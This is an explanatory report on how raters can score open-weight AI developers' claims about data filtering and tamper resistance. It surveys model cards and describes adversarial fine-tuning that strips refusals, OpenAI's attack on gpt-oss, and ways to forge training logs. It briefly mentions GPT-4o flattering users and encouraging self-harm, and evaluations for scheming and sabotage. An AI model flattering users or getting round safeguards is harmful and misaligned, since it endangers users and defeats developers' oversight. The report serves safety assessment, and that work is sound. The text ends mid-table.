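# Scoring open-weight developers' claims about data filtering and tamper resistance

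## What do these claims say, and why are they hard to score?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most developers of such models don't release their training data or code. A developer may still claim that it removed dangerous material, such as texts on making pathogens more dangerous, from the data before training. It may also claim that it trained the model in a way that makes the safeguards hard to remove. Raters, the outside bodies that score developers' safety practices, have to decide how much credit these claims deserve.

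### Weights, training and release

The parameters are mostly weights, numbers that set the strength of each connection between the processing units of a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce them in stages. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards and costs far less, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will be used in hospitals.

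Refusal training is a use of fine-tuning in which the developer rewards a model for declining harmful requests, or shows it examples of such refusals, until it declines most of them. The knowledge needed to answer those requests generally stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over them.

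A company that keeps its weights private has other safeguards besides the model's refusals. Because users reach the model through the company's servers, the company can run separate filters on requests and answers, check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

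None of this restricts a person who has the weights on their own machine. A content filter is a separate program that the user can leave off. The developer can't monitor requests because they no longer pass through its servers. It also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not later change or withdraw those copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues note that this deters many casual users, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere.

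Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Tampering means altering a released model's weights or internal activity to remove safeguards or add abilities. Its best-studied form is adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone trains the released model further to undo its refusals or teach it what the developer withheld. Open-weight developers acknowledge the problem. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which accompanied the company's own open-weight models, says that refusal behaviour is not a durable safeguard for open-weight releases. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that malicious parties could enhance the model's harmful capabilities, and concludes that a rigorous risk assessment should include fine-tuning the model as they might.

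### The two safeguards that remain

Any protection meant to last after a model is downloaded must therefore be built into the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) distinguishes these internal defences, which users cannot easily separate from the model, from add-on filters and monitors, which users can trivially disable. The two internal defences relevant here are data filtering and tamper resistance.

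In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous material from the training data before training the model, usually with automatic tools. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents. The reasoning is that fine-tuning can easily revive knowledge that a model has but suppresses, while an attacker has to teach the model from scratch anything it never learned.

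Developers usually apply tamper-resistant training after pretraining. In one common approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks have little effect. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to make removing a safeguard require something closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Some of these methods overlap with unlearning, which trains a finished model to remove knowledge it already has.

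### Practice, effect and durability

A claim about either safeguard can contain three separate assertions: that the developer carried out the filtering or training, that this work lowered some dangerous ability in the released model, and that the reduction survives tampering. Developers and their readers easily conflate these assertions because a single sentence can contain all three.

In a model card, the document that describes a model, a developer might write, "We removed texts on enhancing pathogens from our pretraining data, so the model lacks this knowledge and fine-tuning will not readily restore it." In this example, the developer is honest, and its engineers deleted every document in the data that matched a list of English keywords. The company's logs would prove that this filtering took place.

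The filter may still have no effect. Perhaps its list missed papers in other languages, and much of the same information survived in textbooks that use different terms. The finished model then answers questions about pathogens as well as it would have without the filter. Nobody at the company lied, but they didn't notice the failure because they hadn't trained an unfiltered model for comparison.

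Casper and colleagues list filtering errors and the many languages of internet text among the obstacles to filtering at scale. They add that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered information, so a dangerous ability might emerge from documents that each look harmless. They also cite a case in which OpenAI researchers found an implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Thinking Machines suggests that filtering might work better in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of specific findings, such as protocols and conditions, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out by general reasoning. The company calls this an open research question, since a capable model may re-derive what the filter removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats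 the range of capabilities for which data curation works as unknown.

Showing that a filter worked requires a comparison. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge could come from a good filter, or from a small or briefly trained model that scores low on everything technical. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained several models of the same design and size (6.9 billion parameters) on filtered and unfiltered data. They gave every model the same multiple-choice biology questions, which serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons-related knowledge, and tested general ability to see whether filtering had also harmed other skills. Few outsiders could repeat this for a commercial model, because it requires the training data and a second training run.

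The effect of filtering is also limited in scope. The filtered models in that study could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool might have fetched. A developer who writes that a model "lacks" certain knowledge may be right about what the weights contain but still mislead a reader who takes this to mean the model cannot help.

A safeguard can have a real effect that fine-tuning later removes. Suppose the invented developer improves its filter and the model's knowledge of pathogens does drop. Someone then downloads the model and restores the knowledge by fine-tuning it on published biology papers. Whether the safeguard has failed depends on how much work this took. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make the job onerous. A durability claim therefore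 means little unless it states the attack budget, which is the data, training steps, computing power and number of attempts that the test allowed the attacker. The corresponding result is the relearning cost, the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring the missing ability up to a stated level.

A made-up example shows how a filter's effect at release differs from a model's resistance to tampering. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 60 percent on a test with four options per question, where guessing yields 25 percent, and its filtered twin scores 30. The filter's effect is 30 points. If the filtered model reaches 58 percent after 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, nearly all of that effect has gone after little training. If it needs 50,000 steps to get there, the effect at release is the same, but relearning takes a hundred times as many steps. Someone who saw only the scores at release could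 not tell these two models apart. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing harmful information does not by itself guarantee that a model will resist fine-tuning.

Claims about tamper-resistant training divide in the same way, though durability matters more for them. Ordinary refusal training also makes a released model give harmful answers less often, but tamper-resistant training is supposed to make that improvement last when someone tries to reverse it. If the improvement does not last, the method is a more elaborate form of refusal training.

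### The rater's problem

A rater wants to reward safeguards that work but has to rely mostly on what developers choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades nine AI companies, includes an indicator on whether companies prevent fine-tuning from disabling safety mechanisms. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

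It is hard to verify that a developer filtered its data at all, because the evidence is in training data that outsiders seldom see. The UK AI Security Institute observed in August 2025 that some large developers had reported looking into filtering, but that the details of their methods and the results were not public. Casper and colleagues found that model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed or how much computing power it spent on filtering. They also warn against treating silence as evidence that a developer didn't filter its data. Durability is easier to test, at least in principle, because a rater with the skill, hardware and money can download the weights and attack them.

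A rater can score these claims in one of three ways. It can credit the stated practice, awarding the points to any developer that reports having filtered its data or trained for tamper resistance. It can require independent attack results, awarding nothing until people outside the developer's control have tried to defeat the safeguard and published the outcome. Or it can apply an evidence discount, giving a little credit for a bare statement, more for the developer's own test and the most for an independent attack result.

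A score that is too high or too low does harm, most immediately to users choosing a model. The trade press presents such grades to business readers as information about suppliers. eWEEK, for example, wrote in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the results raised fresh questions about vendors' governance and safety controls. A firm that builds a product on an open-weight model inherits the model's flaws, and it has a stake in durability even if no one ever attacks the product. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, benign datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training. A company that trusted a grade based only on what the developer said it had done could unknowingly cause the same damage by adapting the model to its own customer records.

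Accurate scores matter to policymakers because nobody can reverse the decision to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues treat the risk that remains after release as depending largely on whether the model's safety training will survive further training, and they recommend staged or restricted release where risks are tolerable only with mitigations in place. An inflated score could tip the decision towards full release of a model whose protection disappears within a day, while a score that is too low could hold back a model that researchers and poorer regions would have put to good use. These decisions are pressing, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from the same month, urges developers to invest in safeguards that remain effective after wide distribution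 and modification. It also describes the available methods as early-stage and technically demanding, so governments have all the more reason to find out which of them have worked.

Inaccurate scoring can also hurt developers whose safeguards work. Filtering can take little compute (O'Brien and colleagues put theirs below one percent of the training run), but it has larger drawbacks. Their stronger filter discarded more than eight percent of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless, and a developer that discovers at the end of a long run that its filter failed may have to retrain the model from scratch. Tamper-resistant methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and they warn that without common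 tampering tests, developers may be tempted to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A developer that accepts these drawbacks gains nothing from the rating if a competitor can earn the same grade with a sentence in a model card, or if the rater gives its working safeguard no credit.

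## What have open-weight developers claimed, and what have they shown?

Developers often mention data filtering, but briefly, and they almost never claim to have used tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, each from a different developer. Six of the ten developers mentioned curating data for safety. Alibaba (for Qwen3) and Google (for Gemma 3) gave the subject one to three sentences, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft gave it a paragraph, and IBM gave it a section. DeepSeek, Z.ai and two others did not mention it. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering.

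These counts reflect how much developers wrote, and Casper and colleagues say they did not intend them as a scorecard. Even the count of six for pretraining filters may be too high, because some of the paragraph-length descriptions were mainly about safety training later in the process. Developers who wrote nothing may have incomplete documentation, or the methods may not yet be good enough to adopt.

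The UK AI Security Institute named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta as examples of developers that had looked into filtering without publishing the details. The institute's technical staff rate data curation and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk.

### What the model documents contain

Google still discloses little about how it filtered the training data for Gemma 4, which it released in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers the filtering of pretraining data in one sentence. The filtering was meant to keep test questions out of the data, to stop the model from reciting its training text, and "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information, and further filtering for "quality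 and safety". The card does not specify whether this further filtering covers weapons or biology, so readers cannot tell whether Google tried to remove dangerous knowledge. It also omits how much text Google removed and how often the filters make mistakes.

Google was more tentative in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure document for the European Union market. It wrote that its processing "may" involve filtering harmful content, and gave pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as examples. The form has a section on removing illegal content, but a developer could complete it fully without mentioning dangerous science, because a published virology paper is legal. Google left blank the optional box for other information about data processing. AIAL's *gemma 4*, an outside evaluation, gave the summary a C.

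Meta's disclosures for Llama 4 cover data sources and red teaming rather than data filtering or tamper resistance. In the model card *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta reports training on 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text or other data) from public sources, licensed sources and its own products. ConductAtlas, a site that compares technology companies' published terms, quotes a passage from the Llama 4 card on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. In that passage, Meta says it pays extra attention to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. Red teaming of this kind tests how a model behaves as released, but reveals little about what Meta removed from the data or how the model would behave after fine-tuning.

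The table below compares these statements with those for other major releases. The gpt-oss row also draws on *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), and the Beam row on Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). "Nothing found" means that no such statement or result was found, though one may exist. Where a row gives an earlier model in the same family, the entry comes from the survey by Casper and colleagues.

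| Model and developer | Claim about filtering | Detail given | Developer's fine-tuning test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" | Reused GPT-4o's filters; roughly halved several biology datasets; no total removed or filter accuracy | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity | SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model; three reviewers commented on the method |
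| Gemma 4 (Google DeepMind) | Filtered for "quality and safety" | Names child sexual abuse material and personal information; no amounts or accuracy | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Nothing found | Data volumes and broad sources only | Nothing found | Consulted subject experts; no outside results found |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Filtered sexual content and personal data | Categories only; leaves filtering for "individual harms" to the future | Nothing found | Gray Swan, Irregular and external red teaming |
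| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Nothing found; calls data curation an "active research question" | None | Yes, with refusals trained away | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | Nothing found; no mention for DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| GLM-5 series (Z.ai) | Nothing found; no mention for GLM-4.5 | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
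| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 (Alibaba) | Nothing found; one to three sentences for Qwen3 | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 (Moonshot AI) | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Nothing found; a paragraph for Nemotron-Nano | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

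Such a list goes out of date quickly. The open models that Reflection compared with Beam in November 2026 already included GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Glimmer. We found no claims about data filtering or tamper resistance for any of them.

Only two developers in the table, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, reported fine-tuning their own models as an attacker might. OpenAI published far more about its method.

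### OpenAI attacks its own filtered model

OpenAI made a fairly specific filtering claim for gpt-oss. It said it reused the filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, to remove certain material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets. They then asked how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

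The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but not enough money to build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding the answers it should give more often. One stage of training rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while the model kept its general abilities. Further training aimed to improve the model's performance in biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

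The researchers judged the results against OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below the threshold, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also had scores from human experts on some tests.

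The biology results varied with the task. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. On a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, every model scored below the expert baseline of 54 percent. The researchers wrote another test from 52 protocols that are not available online. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the other open models on it, but no model reached 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

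The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and trailed it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often only by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was already available.

That comparison was uneven because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could get from those models. The bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little. It also means that the results cannot be used to rank the models by their worst-case danger.

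Fine-tuning had much less effect on cybersecurity performance. The original model did not refuse the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without help. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Further attempts to improve performance, including repeated sampling and a different kind of fine-tuning, added no more than four percentage points.

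The study is strong evidence of how capable gpt-oss was in August 2025, but much weaker evidence that its safeguards work. Fine-tuning removed the refusals, and OpenAI based its case for release on the fine-tuned model's limited ability. A more capable model with the same safeguards could fail the same test.

In the study's only check on the effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data, the researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no substantial difference.

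Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering, but the evidence is narrower than that suggests. The comparison concerns the halved datasets. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data went through the same hazard filters, and if it did, we can learn nothing about those filters from the comparison. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them is a weaker test than training two models that differ only in filtering. The paper also does not measure how much training the model would need to relearn the removed material. The researchers say that further pretraining on the removed documents might have raised the model's ability, but they did not try it.

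OpenAI gave three outside reviewers an early draft, unpublished details of the method and a one-hour question session. The reviewers were METR, which evaluates AI capabilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging protocols and a new test whose answers could not have leaked into the training data. It declined to use a stronger answer-sampling method on every test, drop one protocol test from its threshold, or run an extra comparison with closed models that refuse.

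SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model directly. Wallace and colleagues report that, on four automated tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's model card, which also covers SecureBio's design tasks and manual probing, rates the fine-tuned model below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

The reviewers commented on OpenAI's attack, and SecureBio measured a model that OpenAI had altered. Neither account describes an outsider choosing the attack or carrying out the fine-tuning, so none of this is an independent attack result. OpenAI sensibly kept the altered weights private, but other researchers would therefore have to build their own version to check the scores.

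### Thinking Machines tests without claiming a filter

Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. It made no comparable claim about the model's training data and still regards data curation as an open research question. In *Inkling*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) described the model card as much shorter than usual for American labs and found almost nothing of interest in the separate training-data documentation.

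Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities. It reports that the variants offered no new help on these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Its release post contains no scores, attack budget or list of comparison models for this study. The company also describes training only for compliance, whereas OpenAI tried to raise its model's dangerous abilities as well, so there is less reason to treat Thinking Machines' result as a worst case.

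Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI examined dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for behaviours such as scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models, and that where they examined Inkling's safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

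The outside testing was broader than what OpenAI described for gpt-oss, but this model's developer does not say that any of the four testers fine-tuned it. Unless they did, their findings are little evidence of how durable its safeguards are. "Not meaningfully weaker" than other open models is also a low standard, because fine-tuning can remove those models' refusals too.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both defended release partly by comparing their models with ones people could already download. This can be a sound reason to release a model, because withholding it prevents little if an equally capable one is available. But the comparison is not evidence that a safeguard works, since an unprotected model would also pass if its rivals were equally capable. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could bring open models to a dangerous level without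 any single step looking important. Thinking Machines partly accepts this point, saying that a finding of no advance on existing models is important but not sufficient.

### Reflection filters for other harms

Reflection's Beam report, from November 2026, shows how a broad description can mislead a rater. The company says its safety work includes "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", but the detailed passage describes only removing duplicate text to reduce memorisation, filtering out sexual content, and removing or redacting personal data. Reflection says future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms".

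Filtering out personal data protects privacy, and a company deploying Beam may want a model that saw less pornography. But these filters give no reason to expect that Beam lacks knowledge of pathogens or chemical weapons. A rater who saw only the introductory phrase could give Reflection the same credit as a developer that had worked for months on a biology filter.

Reflection's biology tests do not suggest that Beam has a gap in knowledge. On a SecureBio test of general molecular biology, Beam scored 48.5 percent, above the human-expert reference of 33 percent, and ranked eighth of 13 models. Kimi K3 ranked first with 59.3 percent. The test covers routine laboratory knowledge, which a narrow hazard filter might leave intact, so these scores cannot show whether any of the developers filtered well. Reflection cautions that the scores do not establish whether a model can provide harmful assistance.

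Reflection AI describes Beam's refusal training in much more detail than its safety filtering. It reports that safety examples made up 1.6 percent of one fine-tuning dataset, and that a later stage used five harmful requests for every harmless one. On Reflection AI's own conversational test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. The passage on safety filtering gives no figures for how much text was removed or for the filters' errors.

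Outsiders also tested Beam before release. Gray Swan, a security company, tested its resistance to adversarial prompts and to instructions hidden in outside content, and Irregular evaluated its cyber ability. Reflection also commissioned external red teaming. The report's table of contents lists no separate test of adversarial fine-tuning among the safety evaluations. Reflection rates Beam's effect as "Limited" in all four of its categories of severe risk, meaning that Beam does not materially change the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating therefore has the same limitation as the comparisons for gpt-oss and Inkling.

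### Who claims tamper resistance?

No major open-weight release in the table came with an identifiable claim of tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues found none in the ten language-model families they surveyed, or in a group of image and video models often used to make deepfakes. Google makes no such claim for Gemma 4. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests and resist manipulative prompts, and Reflection trained Beam in much the same way, but neither company presents this training as protection against changes to the weights.

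Some developers also publish separate safety models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which check the requests sent to a main model and the answers it gives. Casper and colleagues consider these add-on filters useful but leave them out of their survey. A rater should likewise not count a guard model as evidence of tamper resistance.

Almost all the claims come from research papers. Researchers have proposed simulating attacks during training, adding noise to a model's internal activity, and pruning parts of the network. Wallace and colleagues cite several such papers as a direction for future work, and say that safe releases will probably need new ways to stop users tuning a model towards certain tasks. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute judged that a few dozen training examples could undo the existing methods within minutes. That may be why developers have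 not advertised these methods.

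## What can outsiders check once the weights are public?

Outsiders who have the weights can test whether a safeguard had an effect and whether the effect lasts, but they cannot directly see whether the developer filtered its data. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, but they acknowledge that nobody can fully reproduce the training without the datasets and code.

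### Different data can produce the same weights

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) gave a reason to doubt that anyone can work backwards from a model's weights to its training data. They asked how a company could prove that a model had not learned from a record that someone wanted deleted. A developer who claims to have filtered its data has to prove much the same thing.

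At each step of training a neural network, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average of those changes. Two different batches change the weights in the same way if their averages match. Thudi and colleagues call swapping one batch for another "forging". A dishonest developer with a full log of its training could find every batch that contained a document it wanted to hide, substitute a batch without such documents that has nearly the same average, and present the altered log as genuine, since the final weights would fit either log.

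Larger batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If the changes that single examples produce have variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has at most a σ²/(bε²) chance of lying further than ε from the overall mean. For example, when σ²/ε² is 100, the chance is at most 10 percent for batches of 1,000 examples and 1 percent for batches of 10,000. Two averages within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so with very large batches, almost any batch can replace another.

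Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They picked training steps whose batch included a particular image and searched at random for substitute batches without it. With large batches, the best substitutes led to weights only about 0.000001 away from the originals. The distance stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew the substitutes from a sixtieth of the dataset.

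Later work found these forgeries less convincing. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated honest training steps to measure the tiny differences that hardware and software cause. The errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who recomputed the steps would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that good forgeries are rare. It bounds the size of the set of data that could pass for the original by ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the error that the verifier tolerates, d is the number of dimensions in the data, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect. If d−r is 20, tolerating a tenth of the error makes this bound ten billion times smaller.

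Both replies help a verifier who has the training log. People who download an open-weight model usually get only the final weights, so they have no training steps to recompute.

Thudi's argument is weaker for a whole subject than for a single document, because the proof assumes that both datasets are random draws from the same source, and removing all of virology changes the source. A model trained on thousands of virology papers will probably answer virology questions better than one trained on none. But a rater who tests this can't tell from the score whether the developer filtered the data, since a failed filter gives the same result as no filter, and a successful one gives the same result as a corpus that never contained much virology.

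### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Many methods measure how well the model predicts the text, because models tend to do slightly better on text they were trained on. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

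Some early results in identifying training texts were misleadingly good. A well-known benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as the comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench* that a simple word-counting program with no access to the model identified 94.7 percent of the training articles, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, because the writing had changed over the years.

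Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, a known training order and saved intermediate versions. They took a version from partway through training and compared text it had already been trained on with text that came later in the same shuffled data. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, six published methods for telling the two apart had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

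Methods that use more compute do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters on random subsets of the data, so that for any given text they could compare models trained on it with models trained without it. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It reached 0.744 when a model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. A rater could hardly repeat this for a large commercial model, since it would have to train many similar models on similar data.

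A developer can also defeat these methods by rewording the text. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on paraphrased documents and tested nine methods on it. The methods performed much worse, although the model kept the underlying knowledge. Even without deceit, it can be hard to tell whether a text was in the corpus. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that natural language is full of repetition and near-duplicates, so a text that was never in the corpus may overlap heavily with texts that were.

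Outsiders will find it especially hard to show that a whole topic was absent from the training data. Suppose a method flags 5 percent of the texts that were in the training data and 1 percent of those that were not, and a rater tries it on 1,000 virology papers. The rater should expect about 50 flags if the developer left all the papers in and about 10 if it removed them all. A filter that missed ten papers would also produce about 10 flags. At best, the rater could detect a filter that hardly worked, and only if the rater knew the false-alarm rate for virology papers. The result would also cover only the papers the rater thought to test.

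### What the speed of relearning suggests

The amount of computing power needed to restore the targeted knowledge is better evidence, although it is indirect. Fast recovery suggests that the safeguard only hid the knowledge, while slow recovery suggests that the model never learned it. Experiments broadly support this reasoning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

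Fast recovery can have other causes. The fine-tuning texts may contain answers to the test or teach the model the test's format. A capable model may also learn a new subject quickly because it knows related subjects, so a model that has read a lot of genetics and biochemistry may need few virology papers. And if the filter had little effect, there is little to recover. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, the smallest filtered models had already caught up with their unfiltered counterparts when the researchers first checked.

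Slow recovery is ambiguous too. The attacker may have chosen poor settings or unsuitable data, or the model may be slow to learn anything. Tamper-resistant training, such as the TAR method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), could also slow recovery in a model that still has the knowledge. Raters need to know which safeguard caused the delay if they are deciding whether to believe a filtering claim, but not if they are interested only in durability.

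Control experiments can rule out some of these explanations. A rater can fine-tune the same model on unrelated text to see how much of the gain comes from further training of any kind. The rater can also teach the model another unfamiliar subject to see how quickly it learns in general. A third option is to use the same attack budget on a similar model whose developer claims no filter. Without such controls, the number of training steps means little. O'Brien and colleagues found it hard to compare published attacks even roughly, because the models, data, batch sizes and other settings differed.

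A rater can also look for leftover knowledge without retraining the model. A linear probe is a very simple program trained to predict something, such as the effect of a mutation, from a model's internal activity. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that such probes can draw out potentially dangerous signals that may be present in biological models after filtering. A successful probe shows that the filter left something behind, but a failed probe doesn't rule out knowledge in a form that a simple program can't detect.

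### The missing unfiltered model

Outsiders seldom have an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data for comparison, and experiments by Maiwald and colleagues show how this can mislead them. The researchers trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, with and without viral proteins in the data. Across sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, filtering made a significant difference to how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins only at the two largest sizes. The small models did badly at this task with or without filtering, so a rater who had only a small filtered model might have attributed its poor performance to filtering rather than size.

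Comparing subjects within a single model only partly solves the problem, because scores can differ between subjects even without a filter. Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered models were much better at predicting the proteins of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, than those of any other viral family. A low score on one family is therefore weak evidence that a developer removed that family from the training data.

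The same gap affects the evidence on Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model that can predict the effects of genetic changes and generate new sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data so that the model would not help people manipulate or design human viruses. They reported that Evo 2 predicted the sequences of these viruses less well than those of viruses that infect bacteria and other prokaryotes, which stayed in the data. The filter probably contributed to this difference, but measuring how much would require an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

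Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested from outside whether fine-tuning could restore what filtering had kept out of the training data. They collected 122 genomes of harmful viruses that infect humans, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 of them and kept the other 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). They used four high-end graphics processors and, to save computing power, cut the model's maximum sequence length from a million DNA letters to 4,096.

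The researchers first measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next letter. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing gives a perplexity of about 4, and better predictions give a lower number.

| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the 110 training genomes | Median perplexity on the 12 unseen genomes |
|---|---|---|
| As released, with shortened input | 3.84 | 3.83 |
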